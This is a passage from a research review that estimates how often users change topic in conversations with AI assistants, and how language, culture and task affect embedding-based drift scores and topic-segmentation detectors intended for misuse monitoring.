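The *ThoughtTrace* label comes closest to an abrupt topic change, but the model that assigned the labels didn't see the assistant's replies. Suppose a user asks for a banana bread recipe, the assistant's recipe mentions buttermilk, and the user then asks how people made buttermilk before refrigerators. The question follows naturally from the recipe, but without the recipe it might look like a jump from banana bread to food history. The WildChat count also doesn't take the assistant's replies into account.

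These methods can also miss real topic changes. Under the rules that Huang and colleagues used, "Thanks, that worked. Now write me a cover letter" might not count as new, because "that" depends on the context. The WildChat procedure misses the return to the bread. Such cases are probably less common than two requests on one topic, but nobody has measured how often either occurs.

### Changes of dialogue act

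*AMULET* (Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, but for changes in dialogue act rather than topic. GPT-4o labeled the dialogue acts in conversations with at least four user messages, including some that Anthropic had paid people to hold with its assistants. The user's dialogue act changed from one message to the next about 73% of the time. When it did, the assistant's dialogue act also changed in about 78% of cases.

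The rate is so high partly because a message can do several things at once. For example, one user writes, "Okay thanks. And what are some typical forms required?" This message has three labels: positive feedback, thanking and asking a question. Ramnath and colleagues treat the whole combination as the message's dialogue act. If the user then asked another question about the same forms without the thanks, that would count as a change of dialogue act.

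According to the paper's summary, people change their "intents" 60–70% of the time. This means that users mix questions, instructions, thanks and complaints, whatever the subject. Someone designing a monitor might misread it to mean that most follow-ups pursue a new aim. The finding was useful to the researchers, who wanted to help AI models judge which of two replies is better.

### The missing count of topic changes

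Nobody appears to have published a direct count of topic changes, abrupt or gradual, in chats with AI. Sinha and colleagues write that users "routinely change topics suddenly", but they cite the work by Soni and colleagues on telephone calls, which is weak support for a claim about chatbots. *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue* (2026) uses the same calls to estimate how long a topic lasts, and warns that conversation with a language model is "intrinsically different", partly because the model waits for the user to finish.

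Several studies come close to measuring this. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) split English ShareChat conversations into stretches of, for example, 10 or 20 exchanges, then used a model to decide whether each stretch had one coherent topic or was "random or tangential". It discarded the second kind to get clean topic labels. A study of topic changes would keep those stretches instead, but this method would still miss a change that fell between two coherent ones.

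*Developer-LLM Conversations* (2025) studies programmers' chats using software that estimates how likely a message is to belong to each of several topics. It counts an "intent shift" when the probability of the first topic drops by more than 5%. This threshold is low enough that a programmer could easily cross it by going from asking about a database to asking about the web page that displays it.

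Yan and colleagues used a model to list the user's separate intentions in each ShareChat conversation. The median was two for ChatGPT and Claude, and one for Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. People who checked 100 of the conversations agreed with about 85% of the intentions. In a typical shared ChatGPT conversation, then, the user seems to start something new once, though it may well be on the same topic, such as a shopping list after a recipe.

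The most direct evidence that unrelated requests are a minority comes from *Using LLMs to Investigate Correlations of Conversational Follow-up Queries with User Satisfaction* (2024), which classified 2,061 samples from the logs of a conversational service. The three most common categories were asking for more information, swapping one condition for another, and adding or specifying conditions. Requests for unrelated information were less common, and even these often explored the same general field, so they weren't necessarily abrupt changes. The classifier left almost 20% of the samples without a label for what the user was doing.

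Researchers did count topics directly in an older setting, web search. Spink, Park and colleagues (2006), in *Multitasking during Web Search Sessions*, studied logs from the search engine AltaVista, grouped into sessions of searches by one user. They found more than one topic in 81% of sessions with two searches and 91% of sessions with three or more. Such high figures suggest that the study defined topics narrowly, and the topic of a two-word search is hard to judge. Still, the figures show that people used one search box for unrelated tasks long before chatbots, and nobody took this as a sign of bad intent.

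### From messages to conversations

A monitor flags conversations, so the more relevant figure is the share of conversations that contain at least one new request. If each follow-up has the same chance $p$ of being a new request, independently of the others, then the chance that a conversation with $n$ follow-ups contains at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The part in brackets is the chance that a single follow-up isn't a new request. Raising it to the power $n$ gives the chance that none of the $n$ follow-ups is.

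| Rate per follow-up | One follow-up | Two follow-ups | Four follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% (*ThoughtTrace*) | 17% | 31% | 52% |
| 36% (Huang and colleagues) | 36% | 60% | 84% |
| 55% (WildChat, broad definition) | 55% | 80% | 96% |

Even at the lowest rate, about half of conversations with four follow-ups would contain a completely new request. At the highest rate, almost all would contain a new request of some kind. The same formula gives more than 99% when applied to the 73% figure for dialogue acts, so a designer who used the wrong count could badly misjudge how common new requests are.

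The assumption of independence is almost certainly false. In *ThoughtTrace*, messages that extend the previous task become more common as a conversation goes on, so a late follow-up is less likely to be a completely new request than an early one. The WildChat figures for late messages also suggest this. Applying one average rate to every follow-up will therefore tend to understate the chance of a new request in short conversations and overstate how much each extra message adds to that chance in long ones.

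Differences between conversations probably matter more. Huang and colleagues read 50 conversations and found that some were strings of loosely related questions, while others worked on a single piece of code or text throughout. If new requests cluster in the first kind, fewer conversations contain one. Suppose each follow-up has a 50% chance of being a new request in a third of conversations, and no chance in the rest. The average rate is still 17%, but only 31% of conversations with four follow-ups would contain a new request, compared with 52% if every follow-up independently had a 17% chance of being one.

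Suh and Chang counted conversations, so their figures can be used as a partial check. They found a completely new request in 14.2% of WildChat conversations, 16.7% of LMSYS conversations and 15.7% of ShareGPT conversations. Leaving out conversations with only one exchange raises the WildChat figure to roughly 36%, as before, and the LMSYS figure to roughly 50%. Both estimates assume that removing duplicates didn't change the proportion of single-exchange conversations.

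The ShareGPT estimate doesn't depend on that assumption. In 60.5% of ShareGPT conversations, a follow-up builds on an earlier task, so at least that share have a follow-up. At most 26% of the conversations with follow-ups therefore contain a completely new request. The three collections rank as one would expect if people on a testing site switch topics a lot and people who share their chats pick the focused ones.

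These shares can't be compared directly with the 52% in the table, because many of the conversations have only one or two follow-ups. But they come from labels on actual conversations, so they don't depend on the independence assumption. They suggest that completely new requests are ordinary in conversations of more than one exchange, though most such conversations probably don't have one.

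## How does the rate vary with the task and the user?

People have far more chances to change the subject in some chats than in others. A chat about a translation usually ends after one reply, while a chat with an AI companion can run to hundreds of messages. But most of the evidence on tasks and users concerns the length or structure of conversations, and only a few studies of programmers come close to measuring topic changes.

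### Three kinds of conversation

Huang and colleagues sorted the 50 conversations they read into three rough kinds: questions about one long opening prompt, series of loosely related requests that each stand alone, and single tasks that the user refines through feedback. They didn't compute drift scores, but the wording of their examples suggests how each kind would score.

Questions about one text can produce a high score without any topic change. In one chat, a user asks why Cash for Clunkers, a 2009 US programme to get people to replace old cars, did worse than hoped. The user links to a paper and then writes, "can you summarize the paper?" That message doesn't mention cars or the economy, so its embedding may be far from that of the opening message, although the subject is the same.

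When a conversation is a series of standalone requests, the score depends on how closely they are related. The four near-identical questions about a model's temperature setting would hardly change it. In the chat about unmade films, the score would probably stay low when the user moved from Christopher Nolan to Wes Anderson, then jump when the user typed two people's names. Conversations made up of standalone requests have the most room for abrupt topic changes.

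The topic can change even in a task refined by feedback, where a change seems least likely because every message should concern the same thing. One of the published examples opens with a request for a tax calculator in Ruby, a programming language. The next message asks for a chatroom program in Python, and the other seven cover features such as private messages, group chats that nobody can join, and emoji. A drift score measured from the opening would probably stay high until the end because of that one early switch. A score measured from the previous message would rise at the switch and then mostly fall back, except at vague messages such as "can you verify your answer".

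### Length by task

In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) measured the length of 37,845 WildChat conversations from Australia by topic. They evidently count a user message and its reply as one turn, since greetings average only 1.05 turns. The last column of the table applies the 17% rate of completely new requests from *ThoughtTrace* to every topic, so its figures are calculated, not measured.

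| Topic | Mean exchanges | Mean follow-ups | New requests per 100 conversations at 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring; health and self-care | 3.13 | 2.13 | 36 |
| Relationships and personal reflection | 2.96 | 1.96 | 33 |
| Creative ideas | 2.91 | 1.91 | 32 |
| Data analysis | 1.39 | 0.39 | 7 |
| Translation | 1.35 | 0.35 | 6 |
| Greetings and chitchat | 1.05 | 0.05 | 1 |

Tutoring chats have about six times as many follow-ups as translation chats, but the rate of new requests per follow-up probably differs, so tutoring chats may not contain six times as many new requests. A student may ask only about photosynthesis for an hour, while someone with ten unrelated emails to translate could paste them in one after another. Each new email could raise the drift score even though the task stays the same.

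The study can't settle this, because it gave each conversation only one topic label. A chat that went from banana bread to a cover letter would count under one or the other. Some of the short translation chats may also come from programs rather than people. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) found that many prompts with identical templates, for translation and other tasks, entered WildChat late in its collection period, and the Australian sample covers that late period.

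In *MonitrLLM* (2026), whose participants reported on their own chats, 80.0% of coding conversations had at least one follow-up, compared with 69.2% for writing and 30.8% for brainstorming. The low figure for brainstorming seems inconsistent with the Australian figure for creative ideas. Small samples may explain this, since 4 out of 13 conversations would give 30.8% and 9 out of 13 would give 69.2%.

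A conversation can be long without changing topic. Conversations that participants called failures averaged 6.1 user messages, compared with 3.1 for successes. Much of the extra length probably comes from people still trying to get the answer they originally wanted.

### Adding to a request

Users can also change what they are asking for without changing the topic. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tracks this with nine *dimensions*, or kinds of detail a request can contain: price, location, the intended person or use, required features, time, alternatives, corrections, comparisons, and explanation or evidence. Software detects them from words such as "budget", "nearby" and "weekend".

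If $D_t$ is the set of dimensions in the user's message number $t$, a follow-up adds a dimension when

$$D_t \setminus (D_1\cup D_2\cup\dots\cup D_{t-1})\neq\varnothing$$

In 670 English conversations from a private commercial collection, 19.4% of follow-ups contained at least one dimension that no earlier message had. The figure was 21.2% in 7,463 conversations from PRISM, a public collection of chats between people from many countries and various AI models.

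Tannenbaum illustrates the method with an invented shopper who wants a light laptop for travel. The shopper's next message, "Under $900, with good Linux support", adds price, and the one after that, "Not that one. Which is better?", adds a correction and a comparison. All three messages are about the laptop. If the shopper then asked for a winter coat under $100, the topic would change, but price would not be new because the shopper had already mentioned it.

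So the similar rates in the two collections don't show that people change topic equally often in both. The count must also grow more slowly in long chats, because there are only nine dimensions to add. In conversations with at least one addition, the first came in the user's second message about 58% of the time.

Tannenbaum's other results are more useful for designing a drift score. The last message typically contains only about 36% of the different content words that the user has typed in the whole conversation. The same number of words drawn at random from the user's messages would cover about 35%, so the overlap is low because one message is short, and it isn't evidence of drift. In about half of the conversations, the last message also leaves out a dimension that came up earlier. For example, a user who has mentioned price may ask only "Which is better?" A monitor that embeds each message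 by itself could give such a question a high drift score.

### Programming

The most direct evidence is for programming, where the rate depends on where people do it. *Developer-LLM Conversations* covers chats in a browser and describes unrelated tasks as common in chats with more than one exchange. Its researchers labelled 383 conversations by hand and found that repeated moves to a different problem were among the frequent patterns. However, they took that sample from the topics with the longest conversations, and 81% of all the coding chats had no follow-up.

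Programmers seem to stick to the task more when the assistant is part of their code editor. In *Programming by Chat*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 11,579 such sessions, most of them short and focused on one task. The developers typically gave an instruction, looked at the result and asked for a change. When they opened a new chat, it was often to give the assistant a fresh start on the same task. People also don't reliably open a new chat when they change the subject.

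*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents, which edit files and run commands themselves. A model sorted the sessions by the user's behaviour. "Mind changers", who redirect the goal partway through, account for 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of other sessions. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of their messages, but few of those messages would count as topic changes.

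A change of goal isn't necessarily a change of topic. In the published example of a mind changer, a developer first wants to hide a command from users and then decides to remove it. That would barely change a drift score. The model also labelled each session by its dominant pattern, so a session with one unrelated request in the middle might not count. The model's label matched the human label in 69 of 100 test sessions, so percentages as small as 4.6 and 8.0 are rather uncertain.

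*On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (2026) gives the clearest comparison between tasks. Participants stated what they intended to do, and the researchers checked whether each message fitted that intention. Between 31% and 47% of conversations, depending on the experimental group, kept to the stated intention throughout. People who intended to debug strayed the least, and those who did typically strayed after their third message, later than people with any other intention.

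This difference between tasks was measured in users' intentions, which can change while the topic stays the same. Someone who stops debugging a function to ask how it works has a new intention but is still talking about the same function.

These studies suggest that an open project keeps a conversation on one subject better than an empty chat window does. I would expect that anyway. Because the studies measured different things, they can't show how large the difference is.

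### Companions and other long chats

The available evidence on chats with AI companions is about length. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) analyses transcripts that users of two companion apps donated. The 47 from Replika have a median of 30 turns, though a few very long ones raise the average to 564. The 98 from Character.AI have a median of 32. The researchers had already removed very short transcripts and some role-play, so a typical companion chat is probably shorter.

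Even a low rate of abrupt topic changes would affect many chats of that length. If the user sends half of the 30 turns, about 14 are follow-ups. If each follow-up has an independent 5% chance of changing the topic abruptly, about 51% of such chats would contain at least one abrupt change, compared with 10% of chats with two follow-ups. Gradual changes, like those in Lesley's call with her mother, could raise the drift score further.

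Ordinary ChatGPT conversations may also be longer than those in the public collections. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) uses the full chat histories of 300 people who had used their legal right to get their data from OpenAI. The conversations averaged 6.0 exchanges, compared with 2.6 for similarly active users in WildChat. They also lasted 16.6 hours on average, compared with 0.4 in WildChat, so people evidently return to old chats, and they may well bring a new topic when they do.

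The assistant can change the subject too. In 18.3% of exchanges, the user followed a direction that ChatGPT had proposed. The share of conversations in which a user did so at least once rose from about 11% to almost 50% over the period the data covers. If an assistant writes a recipe and offers to plan a week of meals, a user who replies "yes please" has done nothing suspicious, even if the conversation moves far from the recipe. The rate of topic changes may therefore depend on the model as well as the user.

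### Differences between users

People's habits with AI differ much more from person to person than they change over time. Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for up to six months and grouped them by how many days they were active. The differences between the groups were about ten times as large as the changes within users. The most active users differed from the others from early on. They sent more messages per conversation and did more professional and creative work.

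That comparison covers the length of conversations, the complexity of sentences, the kinds of task and whether users completed them. It doesn't cover topic changes, since each conversation again had one subject label. It also compares averages, which could hide opposite changes in different people, as Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge.

Other studies also find stable habits. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) found from the opening messages of 7,955 WildChat users that people settle on ways of phrasing requests within a handful of sessions, though what they ask for stays much more varied. In *SWE-chat*, an average of 74.5% of a user's sessions matched that user's most common behaviour type. This overstates the consistency if it includes the 22% of users with only one session, who match by definition. Without them, the figure would be about 67%.

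Studies differ on whether people's range of subjects grows over time. Karnam and colleagues found that their donors consulted ChatGPT on a growing range of subjects over about three years. Less active WildChat users also widened their range, but Copilot users had 10–30% fewer kinds of task and subject areas by the end of their time in the data. The different periods and products may be enough to explain the disagreement. All of these counts are across conversations, so they don't measure topic changes within a conversation.

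So some people likely have a lasting habit of keeping everything in one chat, but this is an inference from other habits.

### One threshold for everyone

If people do differ in this way, one threshold for everyone will put most of the false flags on a minority of users. Suppose one user in ten keeps a single rambling chat for everything, and a monitor flags 40% of that group's innocent conversations but 1% of everyone else's. If all users have the same number of conversations, the overall false positive rate is only 4.9%, but more than four in five of the false flags fall on that tenth of users.

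The choice of innocent examples for setting the threshold can make this worse. Baumann and colleagues report that another team used their coding sessions as a realistic innocent baseline for calibrating monitors of AI agents. Those sessions suit coding agents, but a drift threshold set on them might be far too low for a general assistant.

A designer could instead set the threshold by task, or compare each conversation with the user's own past ones. Setting it by task requires the monitor to recognise the task, which is hard when the task changes halfway through. Comparing with past conversations doesn't work for new users, and it would give the most leeway to users who often change the subject, including any who do so to hide misuse.

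## How do topic changes vary with language and culture?

Habits of changing the subject may also differ between languages and countries. Studies of human conversation offer some evidence of this, but they are tiny, and most describe how people change topic, not how often. No published study appears to compare rates of topic change in AI chats across languages or countries. A monitor could still treat speakers of different languages differently, because a change of language may show up in embeddings as a change of subject.

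### A dinner and some bank meetings

In *New York Jewish Conversational Style*, Tannen (1981) analysed two and a half hours of talk among six friends at a single Thanksgiving dinner in California. Three of them, including Tannen, were New Yorkers of East European Jewish background. She lists several habits the New Yorkers shared, including changing topic abruptly, introducing new topics without hesitation, and bringing a topic up again until somebody responded to it.

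At one point Tannen turned to Peter, another New Yorker, and asked, "Do you read?" He paused, repeated the question and then told her about a novel. Soon they were discussing how busy he was, how little he slept and what each of them ate. Only the opening question was abrupt, and after that the topic changed step by step. Rapid personal questions worked less well with David, a sign language interpreter from Los Angeles, who stalled and asked whether Tannen meant him or a deaf person. Tannen wrote in a later book, quoted in the magazine Moment (2012), that when the others jumped from topic to topic, the guests who weren't Jewish "were often puzzled about what would be an appropriate comment".

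Tannen didn't count the topic changes. A count wouldn't have shown much, because the other three guests never talk on the tapes without a New Yorker taking part, so there is no rate to compare with. She hypothesizes that most New York Jews would find the style familiar, but she suspects that many other New Yorkers, and Jews from elsewhere, use parts of it too.

Her main evidence from outside the dinner is that people recognise themselves in her description of the style, especially couples in which only one partner is Jewish and from New York. This is weak support, since people who don't recognise themselves have less reason to say so. The evidence is also less relevant to topic changes, because the couples complain about interrupting and not listening, not about changing the subject.

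In *Yappari, As I Thought*, Yamada (2015) went back to recordings of six bank meetings and measured the silence before new topics. Two meetings were among Americans, two among Japanese and two mixed, with only two or three managers in each. The silence averaged 6.5 seconds among the Japanese managers and 1.7 seconds among the Americans. Each American closed his or her own topic with a phrase such as "That's all I have". The Japanese example shows a topic change that is abrupt but very polite. After 8.2 seconds of silence, a manager called Tanaka says, "This talk is completely different", and brings up a regional meeting in August.

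A difference of nearly five seconds is large, but the averages seem to come from one meeting of each kind, so one unusual group could account for it. Even with two meetings on each side, chance alone would give both Japanese meetings longer average silences than both American ones one time in six. Yamada connects the silences to a Japanese preference for the group over the individual, and notes that the Americans used the same techniques to a lesser degree. Her figures don't show which managers changed topic more often. In a weekly bank meeting, the number of topic changes probably depends mostly on how much business there is to discuss.

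The order of topics may differ too. According to *Organisation in American and Japanese meetings* (2020), the American managers started with finished deals, while the Japanese managers started with small talk and left controversial matters until later. Americans waiting to discuss business can mistake the small talk for stalling. A monitor that treats topic changes as a sign of misuse could make a similar mistake.

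Topic changes may also vary a lot within countries. Murayama (2012), in *Turn allocation in Japanese business meetings*, found that how people got a turn to speak in Japanese companies' internal meetings depended on the type of meeting and on how the topic came up. Blum Kulka (1994) compared who controlled the topics at Israeli and American family dinners, but used only one dinner per family, which may not be typical even of that family. *Reconsidering comments in family dinner conversations*, a Swedish study of remarks about how people were talking, found so much variation between families with children of different ages that it called far-reaching conclusions about cultures doubtful. The same caution seems sensible for topic changes.

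### Speaking a second language

Language and culture are hard to separate when people speak a language they learned later in life. Earlier researchers often described such speakers as poor at managing topics, and some expected their conversations to be disjointed. In *Negotiating topic changes*, Morris-Adams tested this on three hours of recordings, covering ten conversations between international students in Britain and their English friends. The students came from several countries, including France, Slovakia and Japan, and had lived in England for ten weeks to eight months.

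Morris-Adams counted only abrupt topic changes. She found 29, of which the native speakers made 14 and the students 15. Two conversations had none, and one short conversation had eight. In 27 of the 29, the speakers first showed that the old topic was finished, for instance by laughing, pausing or summing up. The students handled these changes competently, and the two friends usually managed them together.

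This is a rare separate count of abrupt changes, and it works out at about one every six minutes. Riou, who also counted gradual changes, found one topic change every 25 seconds in conversations between friends or relatives. Together, these figures would make only about one topic change in fifteen abrupt, but they aren't closely comparable, because Riou counted even small shifts to a new aspect of a subject. Still, the gap is wide enough that abrupt changes are probably a small minority in friendly talk.

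The two changes that came without warning are easy to explain. An English speaker who was discussing a friend's working hours asked whether the tape was running out. Laura, one of the international students, was comparing opening hours in Germany and Slovakia when she remarked that her friend was starving and had eaten only half of something, which turned out to be a pizza. Her remark seems unprompted in the transcript, but both women could see the pizza. Most of the abrupt changes came in conversations where people were also doing something else, such as filling in a form or reading a newspaper. People also do other things while they type to an assistant, and a monitor has access only to the text.

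The conversation of one student, Bella, also shows how easily an ordinary habit can look like a national one. She tries to start a topic with "so yesterday", but her friend Max keeps talking about students' drinking. A few turns later she tries again and succeeds. Tannen lists such persistence as a feature of New York Jewish style, but Bella was an international student in England.

Bister (2014), in *Topikövergång i textbaserade gruppsamtal*, suggests that improving in a language leads people to raise fewer unconnected topics. Bister recorded eight Finnish-speaking students in five group discussions in Swedish, 128 minutes in all, over about a year. The number of new topics with no link to earlier talk fell during that time. But the students did three different exercises, and the written instructions strongly influenced which topics they raised, so the exercises may explain some of the change.

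Black and Barron (2018), in *Learner pragmatics at the discourse level*, studied how German learners of English connected topics in Skype calls with Irish partners. The learners linked new topics to old ones in much the same ways as the native speakers did, though they had some trouble with connecting words. In one call, the students move from when Uber came to Germany to whether Google owns it, and later to satellite images of their own homes. The topic changes as gradually as it did when Lesley and her mother got from the hailstorm to early mornings.

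*Management of Topics in Online One-to-One English Conversation Instruction* (Jeon, 2012) also found that the two speakers in these voice lessons mostly changed topic together. Problems arose when someone lacked a word, turned down a suggested topic or had a bad connection.

The most informative design had the same people meet in two languages, which kept their background constant. *An Analysis of Topic Management Strategies and Turn-Taking Behavior* (2006) covers ten groups of bilingual people in Hong Kong who made decisions in both Cantonese and English. Eight of the groups managed topics differently in the two languages, as an earlier study had found. The other two didn't, probably because of how well their members spoke English. Someone comparing the same people's Cantonese and English meetings might therefore mistake a difference in fluency for a cultural one.

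All these samples are small. *Topic management in French L2* follows one au pair and her host family. Morris-Adams warns against generalising from her ten conversations to the vast number of people who speak a foreign language well.

### What is known about AI chats

None of this can substitute for the missing data on AI chats, because a group that often changes the subject at dinner may not do so with a chatbot.

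The public collections contain some of the data needed for a comparison. WildChat records users' approximate locations, which Zhu and colleagues point out makes it possible to study behaviour by place. But there is much less data in languages other than English. In the shared chats that Yan and colleagues collected, 61.8% of conversations are in English, 18.0% are in Japanese, and every other language accounts for less than 3%. Each of those other languages therefore has fewer than about 4,300 conversations, many of which will be too short to contain a topic change.

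Researchers also often leave out languages other than English. Tannenbaum kept only English conversations from the commercial collection, and *Talking Past the Machine* (2026), which compares WildChat with typed conversations between people, used only the English conversations from both. This makes sense for studies that rely on lists of English words, but many findings about how "users" behave are therefore about people writing in English.

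*Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) tested whether users and ChatGPT pick up each other's style, using WildChat conversations in eight languages. Its score for this is the chance that a reply contains a certain kind of word when the previous message did, minus the usual chance. For common function words such as pronouns and prepositions, users' average scores ran from 0.016 in Chinese to 0.052 in Italian, and ChatGPT's were higher in every language. These scores don't measure how often topics change, because a user can copy an assistant's style while changing the subject.

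Differences in average conversation length between languages in the same study mostly result from how Blevins sampled the conversations. The sample was limited to conversations of 2 to 10 exchanges and deliberately drawn from the whole range of lengths. An equal number of each length would average exactly 6 exchanges, which matches the 6.0 average in English, Russian and Chinese. Lower averages, such as 3.5 in Portuguese, probably mean that WildChat had too few long conversations in those languages to fill the sample. They don't show that Portuguese speakers have fewer chances to change topic.

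Conversation length may not vary much with language when people are doing the same thing. *Wiki-Talkie* (2026) found very similar patterns in discussions between people on Wikipedia in five languages, with two to five turns the most common length in each. But those people were discussing an encyclopedia, while people use chatbots for many different tasks. If one country's users mostly wanted translations and another's mostly wanted tutoring, their rates of topic change could differ for that reason alone.

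### When a change of language looks like a change of topic

Many innocent users change language without changing the subject. According to *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (2025), most people are multilingual, and most multilingual people *code-switch*, or move between languages within a conversation. In the study's experiments, people did a map task with a chatbot that mixed Spanish and English. They generally enjoyed it as long as the bot mixed the languages predictably, and did worse when it produced phrases such as "la fork".

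In *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) studied how 42 university students in Curaçao and Aruba switched languages with a chatbot when the choice was theirs. Many people there use Dutch, English, Spanish and a local Creole, spelled Papiamentu in Curaçao and Papiamento in Aruba. Each student had two five-minute conversations, one about university life and one about local food and culture. The students changed language between messages and rarely mixed languages within a message. They switched more often when discussing food and culture.

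The islands are unusually multilingual, so people elsewhere may switch less. Switching could also become more common as assistants improve. Bush and colleagues describe earlier research in which people avoided languages they didn't expect an assistant to understand, but the students reported being no less comfortable switching with the chatbot than with a person.

Switching languages could affect a drift score because an embedding may reflect a text's language as well as its meaning. Developers of multilingual embedding models try to prevent this by training them to place translations close together, but the training may not fully succeed. If the embeddings still reflect language, messages in the same language will look more similar than their meanings are, and messages in different languages will look less similar.

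The simplified baking example shows how this works. The recipe request was (4, 3), the flour question (3, 4) and the cover letter request (−3, 4). Now add two more numbers to each embedding, $(w, 0)$ for a message in English and $(0, w)$ for one in Spanish, so that $w$ is the strength of the language trace. The English recipe request becomes $(4, 3, w, 0)$. Its similarity to the flour question in Spanish, $(3, 4, 0, w)$, is

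$$\frac{4\times3+3\times4+w\times0+0\times w}{25+w^2}=\frac{24}{25+w^2}$$

Its similarity to the cover letter request in English is

$$\frac{4\times(-3)+3\times4+w\times w+0\times0}{25+w^2}=\frac{w^2}{25+w^2}$$

The flour question in Spanish therefore looks further from the recipe than the cover letter does whenever $w^2$ is more than 24. These are the drift scores for a weak and a strong language trace:

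| Message compared with the English recipe request | Drift score, $w=1$ | Drift score, $w=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Flour question in English | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Flour question in Spanish | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Cover letter in English | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Cover letter in Spanish | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The language hardly matters when the trace is weak, but when it is strong, a baker who asks about flour in Spanish gets a slightly higher score than one who moves to a job application in English. A designer who had tested only English conversations might set the threshold at 0.51 to avoid flagging the job application, and the monitor would then flag the Spanish question about flour.

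These numbers are invented, and real embedding models will differ in how strongly their embeddings reflect a message's language. A designer could measure this by translating a few hundred ordinary messages, then checking whether each is closer to its own translation than to unrelated messages in the same language. Language switching is a plausible cause of false drift, but the size of the effect is unknown until someone runs this test on the model a monitor uses.

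Results from well-supported languages may not carry over to less-supported ones. Bush and colleagues cite a finding that languages with little training text occupy a narrow region of the embedding space. If that holds for Papiamentu, unrelated messages in it could look alike, so a monitor would miss real topic changes within the language and perhaps overestimate the change when the user moved to English. Language models also still handle mixed-language text poorly, so a message that combines two languages could get an unreliable embedding even if a bilingual reader would understand it.

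Language and topic also tend to change together. Papiamentu or Papiamento and Spanish made up 24% of the students' messages in the conversation about food and culture, compared with 15% in the one about university life. It is ordinary for a student to ask about an essay in English and then about a family recipe in Papiamentu, but the change of language could add to the drift caused by the change of topic, as it does for the Spanish cover letter in the table.

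Existing samples of innocent chats are likely to hide the problem. Yan and colleagues detected the language of each message but then combined the results into one label per conversation, which can't show a switch. Studies that keep only English conversations probably exclude many conversations in more than one language. A monitor tested on such a sample could appear to have a low false positive rate because hardly anyone in the sample changed language.

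## How well can software recognise a topic change, and what happens when it misses one?

Software is good at finding the point where someone has spliced together two unrelated conversations, but in ordinary chat it agrees with human annotators only about as well as they agree with each other. Researchers test such software by comparing the topic changes it marks with the ones people marked. They mostly want it for organising meeting transcripts and customer service calls, or for deciding how much of a chat an assistant has to reread.

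### Scoring a detector

Because most turns continue the topic, researchers usually report *F1*, which gives no credit for turns that the program correctly left alone. F1 combines precision, which here means the share of marked changes that are real, with *recall*, the share of real changes that the program marks:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

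Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Def-DTS*, tested their method on 100 of the character chats that Xie and colleagues had labelled for *TIAGE*. The method marked 286 topic changes, of which 210 matched the human labels, and missed 105 that the labels included. Its precision was 73% (210 / 286), its recall 67% (210 / 315) and its F1 0.70.

A perfect program would score 1. The score for guessing depends on how common topic changes are, and in these chats, boundaries placed at random scored 0.24.

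### From word overlap to language models

The oldest method still in wide use is TextTiling, which Marti Hearst published in 1997. It compares the words in neighbouring stretches of text and puts a boundary where the overlap drops. It works better on long articles than on chat, because short messages on the same topic may have no important words in common. In the baking chat, TextTiling could easily treat the question about replacing the eggs and the one about a cup of flour as separate topics.

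Measuring word overlap takes little computation, so researchers still use it on large collections. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used it to split the ChatGPT and Gemini histories of 2,626 people in the United States, which held more than 1.1 million user messages, into about 395,000 pieces. The method adjusted for short messages and never split a session of ten or fewer user messages. The number of pieces therefore isn't a count of topics, since the entire baking chat would have counted as one piece.

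A trained classifier instead learns from examples people have labelled. Soni and colleagues trained several on their Switchboard phone calls. The best, based on the language model XLNet, had an F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.58 for TextTiling. On the ten typed dialogues from Topical-Chat, the classifier scored 0.59 and TextTiling 0.52.

These figures overstate how well the programs detect topic changes, because each averages the F1 for topic changes with the F1 for turns that continue the topic. With one change every 12 turns, a program that never marked a change would average about 0.48. If XLNet's F1 on continuing turns was about 0.95, which would be unremarkable because they are so common, its F1 on topic changes was only about 0.3. Another classifier had the highest precision in the study, 0.91, but its average recall was 0.50, the same as that of a program that never marked a change.

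Newer classifiers use more of the information at a topic boundary. *CobSeg* (2026) predicts separately whether one topic is ending and whether a new one is beginning. That fits the phone calls, where speakers only sometimes closed the old topic before moving on.

Embedding comparison works like TextTiling but looks for drops in cosine similarity instead of word overlap. A language model can also do all of the topic segmentation from a written instruction. *MemORAI* (2026) prompts the model to act as an expert in analysing conversation and return one list of message numbers per topic.

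Software can place topic boundaries differently from one run to the next. *CIG* (2026) therefore runs its prompt five times and takes a vote. Each proposed boundary counts as a full vote for its own position and half a vote for the positions on either side. The prompt asks for segments of a few hundred words, so the number of topics found depends partly on that requested length.

For each message, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, summarise up to two turns before it and three after. The model then classified the message as a comment, an answer, a development of the current topic, the introduction of a related topic or a complete change of topic. The last two counted as topic changes.

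The table compares F1 scores on the character chats with those on Dialseg711, a set of 711 conversations that other researchers made by joining dialogues on different subjects.

| Method | Character chats | Joined dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Random boundaries | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| TextTiling | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| TextTiling with word embeddings | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| DialSTART (a more elaborate embedding method) | 0.38 | 0.73 |
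| Trained classifier (RetroTS-T5) | 0.58 | – |
| GPT-4o with a plain prompt | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o with the method of Lee and colleagues | 0.70 | 0.98 |

Simple embedding comparison was no better than guessing on the character chats, but it did much better on the joined dialogues. People usually move between related subjects when they talk, so the drop in similarity at a real boundary is often small. A designer who tested an embedding method only on joined dialogues would greatly overestimate how well it works.

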